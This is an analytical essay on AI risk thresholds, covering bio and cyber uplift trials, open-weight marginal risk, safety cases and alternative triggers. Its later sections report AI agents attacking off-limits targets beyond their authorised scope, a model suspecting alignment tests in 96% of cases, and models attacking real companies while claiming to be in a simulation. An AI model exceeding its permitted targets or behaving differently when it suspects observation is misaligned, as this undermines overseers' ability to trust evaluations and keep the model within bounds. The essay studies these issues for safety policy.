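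Few people had expected this. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to forecast the results. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. Test scores had also suggested a larger effect, since o3, a model used in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

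Participants could also use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released a month earlier with ASL-3 protections in case it could help someone make a weapon. The trial is too weak to establish that these protections were unnecessary. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI. The participants were also not very good at using the models, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would.

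*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, the original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. That suggested that most people failed because they lacked practical skill. The new analysis found that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so the others might have done worse even with a good plan. Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

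AI helped novices much more when the work was entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. About nine in ten reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The 4.16 figure is less reliable than one from a fully randomised trial because ten participants alternated between having AI and not having it. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them.

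*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. It adds that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. That is a reason to base thresholds on how much AI helps people with a science degree, as Anthropic does, rather than beginners.

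A trigger based on written tests therefore probably fires too early in biology, but waiting for a trial would often mean acting too late. A researcher who helped run the 2025 trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that it took a team of four more than a year, and that four new leading models came out while participants were still in the laboratory. The post recommends running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. It limits this advice to releases a company can reverse. If a trial finds a hosted model is more dangerous than expected, the developer can tighten its filters, but it can't do that with published weights.

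### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

The first large trial of whether AI helps people hack also found little effect. RAND, a US research organisation, ran it for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026 (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). The researchers set 157 participants three multi-stage practice attacks and gave about half the participants AI tools. Most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical experience. Half of the AI users had at least one request refused.

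These results soon went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tested Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, on the same challenges, using models publicly available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in mainly when a program got stuck.

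People in the original trial had to understand a chatbot's advice and then carry it out, and the agent removed both difficulties. In biology, someone still has to do the laboratory work, so a high test score is currently a better sign of danger in hacking than in biology. Even in hacking, the user's skill can matter. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a competition with 1,078 teams, in which experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents and less skilled ones did worse with them. Nobody assigned the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed in other ways.

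The systems in RAND's challenges had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues point out that testing only attacks omits the help AI gives defenders, and recommend tests in which defenders can detect and counter the attacker. This is a fair criticism of cyber thresholds, since a model that helps both sides equally might not increase the number of successful attacks.

But attackers and defenders may not benefit at the same time. An attacker can use a new flaw immediately, while a hospital may need weeks to install the fix. A company can respond by giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Defenders' gains therefore favor that safeguard over a complete ban, but they are a poor reason to have no safeguard. These gains count for less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than fixing software.

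### Compared with what?

Developers can account for deployment in a capability threshold by setting it at a different level for each kind of release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), from the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, propose this for open-weight models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They consider a model's capability together with the setting in which people use it, the source of the threat, and society's resilience. Because a developer can't monitor or withdraw an open-weight model, they would trigger safeguards at a lower capability level for it than for a hosted one.

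They also note that running and retraining the largest open models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. This makes novices somewhat less of a concern, although a well-resourced group could retrain a model and then share it.

Developers of open models often ask instead how much danger their release adds to what is already available (its marginal risk). Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes this approach to Beam, the company's first open-weight model. It rates Beam as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. The rating means that, relative to comparable open-weight models, Beam does not materially favour attackers over defenders or materially expand the range of threats. A model could therefore be dangerous and still be rated "Limited" if all the comparable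 models were equally dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend assessing marginal risk too, and their basic reasoning is sound. If attackers can already download something just as good, withholding a new model protects nobody and deprives honest users of it. But the marginal risk depends on what the model is compared with. Reflection AI compares Beam with other open models, while *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares a model with other public research and tools, such as internet searches and online forums.

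Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of completing some dangerous task with only the internet, 9% with the best existing open model, and 10% with a new one. The new model makes success five times as likely as it is with the internet alone, but only about a ninth more likely than it is with the existing model. The comparison with the existing model is more useful to a developer deciding whether to publish the new one. A government deciding whether the country needs better defences would find the comparison with the internet more useful, because it includes the danger that earlier releases have already added.

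A baseline that moves with each release also allows risk to rise over time. If every developer may exceed the risk from the most dangerous available model by 10%, eight successive releases can more than double the risk, and 25 can raise it more than tenfold, without anyone breaking the rule. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are open, so the baseline can't come back down, and the least careful developer sets it for everyone else.

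A fixed baseline prevents the drift, but in time it would block even models that add no further risk. A regulator could combine the two by allowing comparisons with current models until total risk had risen by an agreed amount since a fixed date. After that, developers could no longer justify a release by pointing to rival models. An independent evaluator would have to run the comparisons, because a developer could make its own model look harmless by choosing the most dangerous rival model, or by working harder to bring out that model's abilities than its own model's.

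### What is good behaviour in a test worth?

Capability thresholds also leave out propensity. This omission matters a great deal for misalignment but hardly at all for misuse, where the user supplies the intention. Two models may be equally able to sabotage a company's code, but if only one is inclined to do it, that one needs much closer monitoring. Anthropic leaves propensity out when deciding whether a model meets its sabotage threshold, and considers it only when judging whether the company's precautions are enough.

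Tests of behaviour can reveal problems that capability tests miss. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a study of penetration testing, in which a company has someone attack its systems to find weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and gave an AI agent to one person in each pair, chosen at random. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same practice network. People with AI found more real weaknesses and reached more of the network, but attacks on off-limits targets also increased sharply, even though nobody in the study was malicious. Which targets the agent treated as allowed could change during the work, depending on what it had already explored and what the person told it, and having a human supervisor was not enough to keep it within bounds.

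Good behaviour is harder to interpret because a model may behave well only when it suspects a test. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests a model's inclinations.

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 independent tests on such a model and see no harmful behaviour. If it behaves the same way everywhere, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if it always behaves well when it suspects a test, 960 of the results are no evidence of how it behaves at other times. The remaining 40 support an upper bound of only about 7% on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test. Even that bound may be too low, because the model might suspect a test without mentioning it.

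The 96% figure is not evidence that the model was pretending. The model may have considered that it was in a test and dismissed the idea, and a well-behaved model might also wonder about this. Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In some of the 2026 incidents, models attacked real companies while insisting that they were in a simulation. Evaluators therefore can't correct for test recognition just by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than their results.

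For now, companies should tighten their safeguards when a model does badly on tests of its behaviour, but be slow to loosen them when it does well. This policy would give them a reason to train the model on situations like the tests until the bad results disappeared, whether or not its behaviour improved elsewhere. Outside evaluators can make such training harder by keeping some of their tests secret and changing them often.

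### Other triggers

Developers or regulators could base safeguards on something other than a capability threshold alone. Each alternative needs its own measurements, and a company could game any of them.

| Trigger | What someone must measure | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage or access | The number of users, and the systems the model can reach | Divide users among resellers, or extend access in steps just below the limit |
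| Tiers combining capability and safeguards | The model's full ability, and how well the safeguards withstand realistic attackers | Hire a weak red team, or plan for a weak attacker |
| Safety case | Every fact on which the argument depends | Make a narrow claim, or leave out inconvenient evidence |

A threshold on usage or access would require stronger safeguards once a model had a certain number of users, or could control something important, such as a power grid or the company's own training code. This works well for scams, where harm grows with the number of users, and for misalignment, where it grows with the model's permissions. It is a poor defence against biological weapons, because one customer may be enough to cause the harm. It also works badly for open-weight models because, as Tse and colleagues observe, decentralised release makes it hard to track how far a model has spread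 or what people do with it.

Under a tiered policy, developers still test for capability, but the restrictions that follow depend on how the model would be released and whether its safeguards hold. If a model could help a novice make a weapon, for example, the developer might have to add filters and monitoring before offering it to the public. If a red team got past the filters, only vetted customers could use the model, and the developer could not publish its weights. OpenAI's policy and the EU code already combine capability with safeguards in roughly this way, which answers much of the objection about deployment.

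The weak point is testing the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that a developer has little reason to build the most powerful attack it can, because if the attack works and the developer has no remedy, it must admit that it is knowingly releasing a model people can use to do harm. They recommend that outsiders lead this testing, but caution that funding can bias outsiders too.

A *safety case* sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is acceptably safe. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. A developer might claim that releasing a hosted model won't materially raise the chance of a biological attack, and argue that novices lack the laboratory skill to use the model's advice and that the model's filters stop most people who have the skill. A reviewer could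 object that the first argument relies on a trial of 2025 models, and ask for a newer trial. A safety case can include the attackers, obstacles and defences that a capability threshold leaves out, and readers can see how much the conclusion depends on each.

A safety case can also become an exercise in confirming what the company has already decided, which safety engineers call "paper safety". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises current proposals for AI because developers would write the safety case late and rely mainly on not having found problems in tests. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout the design, not just because test flights succeed. The paper recommends that developers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Some researchers have suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", which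 argues that the system is dangerous, to counter one-sided arguments. According to the paper, authorities including the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them.

Safety cases also take a lot of work, and demanding a full one for every small chatbot would be wasteful. Capability is probably still the best basis for deciding which models need one. A rough test is good enough for this, because a false alarm would mean some extra analysis for the developer but would not block the model's release.
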